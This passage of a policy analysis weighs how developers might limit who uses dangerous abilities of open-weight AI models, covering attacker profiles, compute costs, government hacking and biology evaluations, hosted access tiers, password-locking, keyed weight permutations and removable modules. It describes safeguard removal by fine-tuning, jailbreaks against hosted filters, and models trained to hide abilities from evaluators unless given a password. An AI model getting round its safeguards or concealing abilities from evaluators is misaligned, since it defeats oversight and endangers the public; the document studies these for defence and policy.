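Ranking attackers from weak to strong leaves out some of what determines whether a limit on users works. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Several policies didn't describe any attacker. Major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, had mostly published no descriptions of attackers by April 2026, although, unlike developers of closed models, they can't correct a mistake after release.

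Zhang instead rates an attacker separately on six attributes, and gives two imagined examples.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Can run a model without help | Can build automated tools around a model |
| Knowledge of the field | Graduate training in microbiology | Knows the basic concepts of hacking |
| Organisation | Works alone | Five people with an informal leader |
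| Equipment | A shared university laboratory | Hacking tools and rented servers |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to a week |

A check on applicants' institutions would probably admit the researcher, who has a university address and a plausible reason to want a biology model. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who also had legitimate access to the bacteria he used, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Asking the university about the particular project would stop someone like that only if somebody there was paying attention to the work.

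The criminal group has no institution to name, so the same restriction would deny it access. But the group wants money within a week and will use the best tool it can get that day. It therefore loses only the advantage that the restricted model has over the next best one.

Zhang's description of the researcher is slightly inconsistent. Zhang rates the researcher as able to run a model independently, but describes them in the text as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots. If the text is right, restricting access to the weights hardly matters, because the researcher would use a hosted model anyway.

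How much a temporary gate prevents also depends on how long plots take to prepare. Zhang cites data on American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016, of which 272 had usable dates. A quarter of those plots took up to 20 days to prepare, and half took up to about 95 days. A six-month gate would outlast more than half of plots like these if they began on the day it started. The plotters might still attack without the model, so the gate would prevent only what the model could have added.

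### What it costs to run the largest models

The largest open-weight models of 2026 are too big for most people's computers. GLM-5.3 has the same 753-billion-weight design as GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, TechInformed reported. The next table estimates the hardware each model needs, assuming one byte per weight and Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each and cost about $32,000 in early 2025. The estimates are rounded up to whole servers of eight chips.

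| Model | Size of the file | Chips needed just to hold it | Chips in whole servers | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 753 GB | 6 | 8 | $256,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 20 | 24 | $768,000 |

Halving the size of the weights would cut the number of chips needed to run Kimi K3 to 16, which would cost about $512,000. Either way, very few terrorists could afford the chips. Zhang sets the budget levels using a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000.

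Renting chips makes the barrier much lower. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, eight cost about $4,000 for a week, which is within the budget of many of those plots. Legitimate users also rent chips. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Paying a host by the token is cheaper still. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The same attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

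The cost of using GLM falls from $256,000 to $4,000 to $46 as someone else does more of the work. Each step down involves another company that could check its customers, although a cloud company usually doesn't see the output of a customer's private model. Know-your-customer checks are therefore most useful against people who can't afford their own machines, including most of the ordinary users and skilled developers.

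People who can tolerate slow output can also avoid the checks by running a model on their own computer. In January 2025 a Hugging Face engineer published a parts list for a $6,000 computer that had no graphics chips but could run the full version of DeepSeek's R1 at six to eight tokens a second. At seven tokens a second, a million tokens take about 40 hours. That is fast enough for someone asking questions about chemistry but far too slow for a hacking attempt that uses 100 million tokens.

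Fine-tuning a large model costs more than running it. Zhang estimates that a set of chips for fine-tuning an open-weight model costs $50,000 to $1 million, and that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs $1 million to $10 million. Because of this expense, Tse and colleagues think that well-resourced groups pose most of the risk from modified frontier models. But if one group publishes its modified model, others can use it without paying for the fine-tuning.

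### Marginal risk depends on what people can already download

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and co-authors proposed a way to estimate the marginal risk of open models. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out, then works out how large the risk already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of what the open model adds, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and co-authors found that most earlier studies of open models left out some of these steps, often the comparison with what people could already do using a search engine or a closed model.

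How much misuse a limit on users would prevent can change within weeks. Suppose a developer had finished a model in June 2026 that scored 50% on the hacking test ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model for hacking at the time, scored 24% in a British and American government test, so the new model would have been 26 points ahead. That lead would have fallen to 18 points when the weights of Kimi K3, which scored 32%, came out. GLM-5.3 then scored 54.4%, by Z.ai's own measurement. After 28 August, attackers could have downloaded a model at least as capable, at least on this test, so limiting who could use the new one would not have held them back. Different teams ran the tests, so the gaps are approximate.

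The right baseline for judging how much an open-weight model helps criminals is the best other model they can get to cooperate. A closed model's full score is too high a baseline, because criminals can't use all the abilities of a model that refuses to help them. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards all failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. If so, GLM-5.3 added more for criminals than a comparison of raw ability with Claude would suggest. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and someone with different techniques might have had more success against Claude.

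Developers often compare their models with different baselines or assume different attackers. Zhang argues that their estimates of marginal risk then can't be compared, even if they appear to measure the same thing.

### What the models add to hacking

The evidence is best for hacking, because a tester can let a model attack a simulated network and record how far it gets. AISI used two kinds of test for its July comparison. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from ones suited to a data analyst with no hacking experience to ones that normally require ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, published in June, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

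The second kind of test included The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

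Two weeks after the American assessment of GLM-5.2, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |
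| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Although the model completed only one attack in ten, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one works. But the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target. The model also started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first few failures might alert somebody. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once somebody had given it access.

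GLM-5.3 was a larger advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

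This difference matters a lot to Zhang's criminal group. Kimi K3 couldn't produce the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tests, but GLM-5.3, which the group has, can build a working attack from beginning to end. A limit that kept GLM-5.3 from such groups would have prevented some real attacks until someone published an equally capable model. A state with its own professional hackers would have lost much less, because the model mostly saves it time.

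Closed models have improved since the July tests. By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). The four-to-seven-month gap may therefore have widened again for a time. AISI had warned that its July figure didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April.

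Documented attacks are fewer than the test results might suggest. The clearest case involving an open-weight model is the South Korean break-ins, reportedly carried out with a DeepSeek model. Attacks using hosted models are also well documented. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic said it had banned the accounts it identified.

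But a count of known cases is biased towards hosted models. Anthropic found that group by monitoring its own service, while nobody monitors a model on a private machine. Investigators may learn which model an attacker used only if the attacker leaves the software behind. The short list of known attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

The Anthropic case also suggests that hosting a model doesn't by itself keep out well-resourced attackers, though it does give the host a chance to notice and stop them.

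### What the models add to biological weapons

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, but a person making a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and notice when an experiment is going wrong. This work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words. A novice who lacks it may fail even with correct instructions, so a model's high score on biology questions is only indirect evidence of danger.

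Two trials with novices support different conclusions. In March 2026 researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley published a comparison of novices who used several leading AI models with novices who could use only ordinary internet searches. Zhang reports that the novices with AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately. The models were closed models from 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, but open-weight models have since matched or passed their general capability.

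In the other trial, held in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core steps, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. So models from 2025 helped novices a great deal on paper and much less in the laboratory, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and models have improved since.

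For people with more skill, the most relevant experiment is one OpenAI ran before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might, and compared the result with o3, its own closed model, and with leading open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The fine-tuned versions scored below o3 overall, and o3 was below the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". On biology, they were about equal to the best existing open-weight models or slightly better. OpenAI judged the difference small and published the weights.

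The comparison was more reassuring about the risk added by one more release than about the total risk. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, came within 1.2 percentage points of o3, according to Zhang. The best models on that test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Several developers had reached nearly the same level, so each could argue that publishing one more model made little difference.

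Government tests of the 2026 models have shown more about whether the models will answer than about whether their answers are correct. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The test didn't measure the accuracy of the answers. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus for a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't say whether a virologist checked the answer.

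The Next Web reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users began asking about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model, and that experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts. Some of these users may only have been curious, and there is no public sign that any of them built a weapon.

A user whom OpenAI bans can still download another model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest safeguards in a few closed models, but warned that these safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable open-weight models will answer the same questions. By the same reasoning, restricting a model to vetted biologists would offer little security if everyone else could get the same answers from another open-weight model.

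The strongest argument for restricting biological abilities anyway is the size of the possible harm. Suppose limiting who can use a new model prevents one attack every thousand years, and that attack would have killed a million people. The limit then saves a thousand lives a year on average, although in most decades it would appear to have done nothing. Nobody knows the probability of such an attack, and a small error in it would greatly change this estimate. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government testing institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern.

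Better measurements would help, but the methods are still unsettled. NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. A developer that is unsure can restrict a hosted model and keep testing, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether to release it before knowing how much it could help such a programme.

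### How long do built-in safeguards last?

Developers would have less need to choose their users if a published model reliably refused to help with harm. At present, refusals depend heavily on how the request is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests in which CAISI clearly stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks, which didn't state one. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint government test, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused only occasionally when AISI tested it.

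Those tests left the models' own safeguards in place. Somebody with the weights can also remove those safeguards, and Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training is often enough. Some developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge after training, but this has tended to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it, and researchers have recovered it. Others are trying to build safeguards that would take almost as much effort to remove as retraining the model. Tse and colleagues consider this promising but not yet reliable, and warn that some tests have made safeguards look more durable than they were.

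Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous abilities more when the model is larger. Ordinary tests may therefore miss more dangerous ability in a large model that behaves well than in a small one.

Weak safeguards still prevent accidents and discourage casual users who won't look for another version. They do very little against a professional team, or against an ordinary user who has downloaded that team's work.

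A developer gets more durable protection by removing dangerous material from the data before training. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and co-authors tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights. They filtered out text about biological threats, then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks.

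Filtering has limits too. O'Brien and co-authors found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool, though it has to look up what an expert would already know. Their models were also about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and Tse and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, but the model still came close to o3 on the troubleshooting questions.

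Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. The most dangerous virology appears in a fairly small and recognisable set of papers, and a model trained without them can still help a student with genetics. But a model learns to write exploits partly from ordinary programming, so filtering out everything relevant would make it a poor coding assistant. Developers therefore have more reason to restrict access temporarily when the risk is hacking, so that defenders have time to fix flaws. For biology, giving everyone a filtered model may be safer than giving a thousand laboratories an unfiltered one, because the filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge, whereas the unfiltered one could leak.

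## Can approved users be given abilities that the public does not get?

Restricting a whole model to keep criminals from using its hacking skills also keeps ordinary programmers from using its coding skills. A developer could instead give everyone the model and restrict only the dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this with models they host. It is much harder with a model that anyone can download, and researchers have so far tested the most direct methods only on models far smaller than the leading ones.

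### One model with two sets of filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Like the June versions, they share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but classifiers (separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse) check requests to it. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers it. Opus 4.8 does this for hacking questions and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Approved organisations use Mythos, which has looser filters in their field.

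Most people lose very little by this. When the original Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic reported that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Biologists lose more, because in June the filters sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, though Anthropic has since reduced the number of false alarms.

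OpenAI started a similar programme for security work in February 2026, with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It was called Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a product called Daybreak. OpenAI's programme has two tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three.

| Tier | Who may apply | What approval unlocks | Main limit |
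|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Research into the most severe techniques | 25 users |
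| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Usual safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Tse and colleagues left open what an applicant must show to count as "vetted", but Anthropic has specific rules. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and should hear back within two days. A decision on Red Team Access takes two weeks or more. A company that tests other firms' security can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic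 reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Anthropic can look up some of this, such as an entry in a public register, but it relies on the applicant's word for other parts, including whether the applicant runs background checks on its staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat biology separately, so when Anthropic approves a security firm, the biology filters stay as strict for that firm. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and the review covers their biosafety and security controls.

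### What the host can still do after approving someone

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an approved user's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It keeps most approved users' requests and answers for 30 days, which lets it see such activity. If an organisation adds a seventy-sixth person to Red Team Access through the API, all its workspaces lose that access until it is back within the limit of 75.

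Anthropic also forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline. An approved security firm needs further permission before using the model on a client's behalf. Usually, the client receives the finished report and doesn't use the model directly.

A stolen login is less useful than a stolen model file. The keys that let software log in with Defense Access expire within seven days. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on a list, and keeps reduced refusals off until an approved user or an administrator turns them on.

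But the dangerous abilities are still in the model that the public uses, behind the filters. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the model's filters for over 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any request. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a narrower jailbreak.

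Hosted tiers also don't help users who need to run a model on their own machines, because the filters and the list of approved accounts stay on the server. To restrict an ability in a downloadable model, developers have to build the restriction into the weights.

### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest method is to train a model to use an ability only when a password appears in the request. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and co-authors trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the request contained the password. They wanted to test whether safety evaluators could uncover hidden abilities, but other researchers have proposed using passwords to control access. One group trained a model to refuse every instruction that lacked the right key. Another built a system called SudoLM, which locks particular areas of knowledge.

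Anyone who can fine-tune a password-locked model can get around the password. The ability is still in the weights, and training has only suppressed it when the password is missing. Greenblatt and co-authors recovered the locked abilities by fine-tuning on a small number of examples. Password-locking therefore offers almost no protection once the weights are published, though it might still suit a hosted model, where the host controls fine-tuning.

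### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a "tiered language model", in which the secret is how the weights are arranged rather than something in the user's request. The developer publishes one file, which works as an ordinary model for everybody. Approved users also receive a key, which lists weights to swap with each other. After the swaps, the model contains the same numbers in a different arrangement and has an extra ability.

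Moving stored numbers around can change the result of a calculation. For example, (*x* + *a*) × *b* has 2 stored in place *a* and 5 in place *b*. If *x* is 1, the result is 15, but swapping the two stored numbers changes it to 12.

In a tiered model, the key swaps about 5% of the weights. It exchanges single neurons in different layers, and also attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words matter for the next one. A developer can't add such a key to a finished model, because the swaps would break it. El Feghali and colleagues therefore train both arrangements from the start, in two stages.

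**Joint pretraining.** Both arrangements learn to predict ordinary public text. The weights that the key will move, called *S*, learn only from the errors of the keyed arrangement. The other 95% learn from the errors of both, counted equally. Since its errors don't change *S*, the public model learns to depend mostly on the other weights, which makes it less sensitive to later changes in *S*.

**Private fine-tuning.** The developer then freezes the 95% and trains *S* on the restricted material, with the key applied. This would still disturb the public model somewhat, because *S* is part of it too, so the training objective includes a penalty for any change in the public model's behaviour. In slightly simplified notation, the developer adjusts *S* to make this quantity as small as possible:

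*L*(*S*) = E₁[ℓ(*k*(*x*), *y*)] + β × E₂[KL(*q*₀(*x*) ‖ *q*(*x*))]

- *x* is a piece of text, and *y* is the token that really comes next.
- *k*(*x*) is the set of probabilities that the keyed model gives to each possible next token.
- ℓ is the prediction error, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to *y*. It is close to zero when the model was confident and right.
- E₁ is the average over the private training text.
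- *q*(*x*) is the set of probabilities that the public model gives now, and *q*₀(*x*) is the set it gave before private fine-tuning began.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* has moved from *q*₀. It is the sum of *q*₀ × ln(*q*₀/*q*) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero if nothing has changed.
- E₂ is the average over public text.
- β is a number the developer chooses. A higher β protects the public model more and leaves less freedom to teach the keyed one.

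Suppose the public model gave two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10% before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning shifts these to 80% and 20%, the KL term is 0.037. If it shifts them to 50% each, the term is 0.368, about ten times as much. The term therefore penalizes small shifts only lightly, but the penalty grows quickly as the shifts get larger.

### What the keyed models learned, and what it cost

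El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights. Models of that size can't do anything very dangerous, so the experiments used harmless abilities as stand-ins. The larger model learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens. With the key, its predictions of Spanish improved steadily and its English stayed about as good, while the public arrangement got no better at Spanish. In a separate experiment, the same model learned to follow instructions, and another AI model judged the answers. The keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85%, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%.

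The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, each giving a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. It recalled all 400 perfectly with the key and none without it.

Training both the public and keyed arrangements at every step would roughly double the cost of pretraining. El Feghali and colleagues found that training the keyed arrangement only at every twentieth step added about 5%, with little loss of quality. The public model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same accuracy, so a developer would probably pay roughly 11% more for a public model of equal quality. That is a real expense for a leading developer, but much less than training a second model.

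The method can have more than two tiers. El Feghali and colleagues gave a model with 180 million weights three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, and the model kept each language after it was trained on the next. Higher tiers include everything in the lower ones, so the method suits security clearances better than professions. If hacking were in the first tier and virology in the second, every approved virologist would also get the hacking ability.

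### How secure is the key?

People who download a tiered model have all its weights, including those that hold the restricted ability, and can study them for as long as they like. El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks on the model that had memorised the biographies.

In one test, the attacker had half of the biographies and fine-tuned the public arrangement on them to try to recover the rest. After 100 passes through that half, the model still recalled none of the others and did no better than a model that had never seen any of them. The same kind of fine-tuning would probably have unlocked a password-locked model.

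Another attacker had only some of the correct swaps that make up the key. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of them, then rose steeply.

The third attack used a simple detector to look for traces in the file. The detector identified the movable parts from the size of the weights, with an F1 score of about 54%, where 100% is perfect. (F1 combines the share of the detector's guesses that were right with the share of the movable parts it found.) This narrows the search but doesn't reveal which parts swap with each other.

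These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about dangerous skills. The biographies were random, so learning half of them does not help a model predict the other half. But somebody who trains the public arrangement on a thousand working exploits will probably teach it to write new ones, even if the locked weights don't help. In this respect, a tiered model can be no more resistant than a model trained on filtered data.

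An attacker may also be able to check guesses about the key without having any of the private text. The keyed arrangement can predict ordinary English too, so the attacker could search for swaps that leave the model fluent. El Feghali and colleagues didn't try a systematic search of this kind, and they say they have no cryptographic proof of security. The number of possible keys is enormous, but that doesn't make the scheme secure if its structure helps an attacker narrow the search.

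A key can leak even if it can't be broken. The key takes up about 13 kilobytes for the 650-million-weight model, and El Feghali and colleagues estimate about 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion weights, which is small enough to email. They present this as an advantage over handing out extra weights, but the small size makes the key easy to leak as well as to distribute. Everyone in a tier has the same key, so nobody could tell from the key alone who leaked it. A key shared with 1,000 laboratories would be about as likely to leak as weights shared with them.

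In one way, a leaked key would do more damage than a leaked model. The public file may already be on hundreds of thousands of computers, and the key would unlock every copy. The developer could use a new key for its next model but couldn't change the key for copies already downloaded.

### Leaving the dangerous part out of the file

A developer can avoid this problem by putting the restricted ability in a separate module and not publishing that module. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, has a similar design. Different organisations train modules on their own data, and whoever runs the model can include or leave out each one. The institute tested versions with up to 37 billion weights. But it designed FlexOlmo to let organisations contribute data without handing it over, so the tests don't show whether leaving out a module reliably removes a dangerous ability.

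El Feghali and colleagues make two objections to withholding some weights, and neither seems strong. The first is that it undermines an open-weight release, but their own method withholds a key, which has the same effect on anyone without approval. The second is that sending modules securely becomes impractical as models grow. By their estimate, though, a LoRA adapter (the usual kind of small add-on) for a model with 100 billion weights would take up 1.9 gibibytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 16 seconds. A developer could also put a different fingerprint in each laboratory's module.

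The most relevant research on removing abilities this way is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It describes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the text. Training always updates the virology module but updates the general weights only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mostly in the module, which the developer can later delete.

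A random module is also switched on occasionally while the model trains on general text. This trains the general weights to work with or without any particular module.

Roland and colleagues score the modular model on each subject by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. The score is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model needed to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means the two models are equally good, and a score of 0.6 means the modular model is as good as the ordinary one was 60% of the way through training.

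Their first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics, with four of the topics in removable modules. They compared GRAM with data filtering, which takes a separate training run for each set of topics, and with MaxEnt, which is meant to remove topics from a finished model. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on a few stories about the removed topics.

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after the attack |
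|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Deleting the module for stories about aliens worked roughly as well as never training on the topic. The model scored 0.77 after the deletion, about the same as a model never trained on such stories. Both scores are high because much of what a model needs to predict these stories is ordinary English. The attack undid nearly all of the forgetting that MaxEnt had produced.

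In the next, more realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised skill. One GRAM model nearly matched five separately filtered models, using a fifth of their total training compute. It could also run with any combination of its four modules, which gives 16 versions. An approved virologist could have the virology module without the cybersecurity one, which a tiered language model with ordered clearances wouldn't allow.

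GRAM did much better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. A developer can't have experts read trillions of tokens, so some dangerous documents will be treated as general text. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and trained models with 400 million weights. On the restricted subjects, the filtered model scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60, where lower is better. According to them, once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. But they removed the labels at random, whereas a real developer would more often miss borderline documents. They list such errors as a question for future research.

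A developer may not need GRAM to withhold a module. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on general text alone, then taught it each restricted subject through a separate LoRA adapter. In a model with 800 million weights, the adapters worked about as well as GRAM, and using them is closer to what developers already do. However, they performed worse when several were active at once, and they did no better than filtering when half of the labels were missing.

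### Which method could work with a public download?

| Method | What the public can download | What approved users get | How an outsider might get the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted tiers | Nothing | Looser filters on a server | Get past the filters or use somebody else's account |
| Password-locking | A model with the ability intact | A password | Fine-tune on a few examples |
| Tiered language model | A model with the ability in scrambled form | A key of some kilobytes | Obtain or reconstruct the key, or teach the ability again |
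| Withheld module | A model without the module | The module, or hosted use of it | Obtain the module, or teach the ability again |

A withheld module looks like the best way to publish a model while restricting one of its abilities, because the public file contains no hidden part for an attacker to unlock. Approved users of a tiered language model need only a small key, but the developer would be relying on nobody ever finding or leaking it.

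The developer would also have to decide how approved users get the module. Copies could leak, so it could instead run the complete model on its own servers for approved users and let everyone else download the version without the module. A hospital could then run the public model in its own building, and a vaccine laboratory could use the complete one through a monitored account. Some laboratories will refuse to do this because they would have to send their research questions to the developer.

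Roland and colleagues suggest deleting dangerous modules before an open-weight release. In Anthropic's July post, Amodei also mentioned this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model on the market and isn't sure it ever will.

The largest gap in the evidence is that neither method has been tested on a very large model. The biggest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3, and the biggest tiered language model had 650 million. Up to 5 billion weights, larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, which is a favourable trend. But Roland and colleagues point out that this is a relative measure. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at those subjects than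 smaller ones. A very large model might therefore be able to help somebody make a weapon even if it lags well behind its unrestricted version.

It is also unknown whether the separation survives the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, and they haven't yet worked out how to teach a GRAM model to follow instructions. They also gave their attacker only about half a million tokens on each subject. O'Brien and co-authors used about 600 times as much against their filtered models, and a professional team could collect more.

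Separating hacking from ordinary programming may be as hard with modules as with data filtering. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the general weights learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but nobody has tested whether deleting such a module would make a capable coding model worse at breaking into a computer.

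## Can one country's rules work while others keep publishing?

A government can order its own developers to withhold a model or remove a dangerous ability from it, but it has no such power over developers abroad. If one of them publishes an equally capable model, people who can't get the restricted one will download that one instead. Economists call this substitution, and it limits what any national rule can achieve.

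Foreign developers quickly advertised substitutes after the US order against Fable 5 in June 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and marketed it as a model that any company could download and run regardless of borders, according to Lawfare. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats all three announcements as responses to the order. The order probably prompted the marketing, but it can't have prompted the development of the models, because training a large model takes months.

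GLM-5.2 was also only a partial substitute. It scored 51 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Fable 5 scored 60, according to figures the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) collected on 17 June in *How far behind is open-source AI?* Someone who wanted help with routine programming might not have noticed the difference. A restriction can therefore stop mattering for easy tasks while still keeping people from the hardest ones.

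### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

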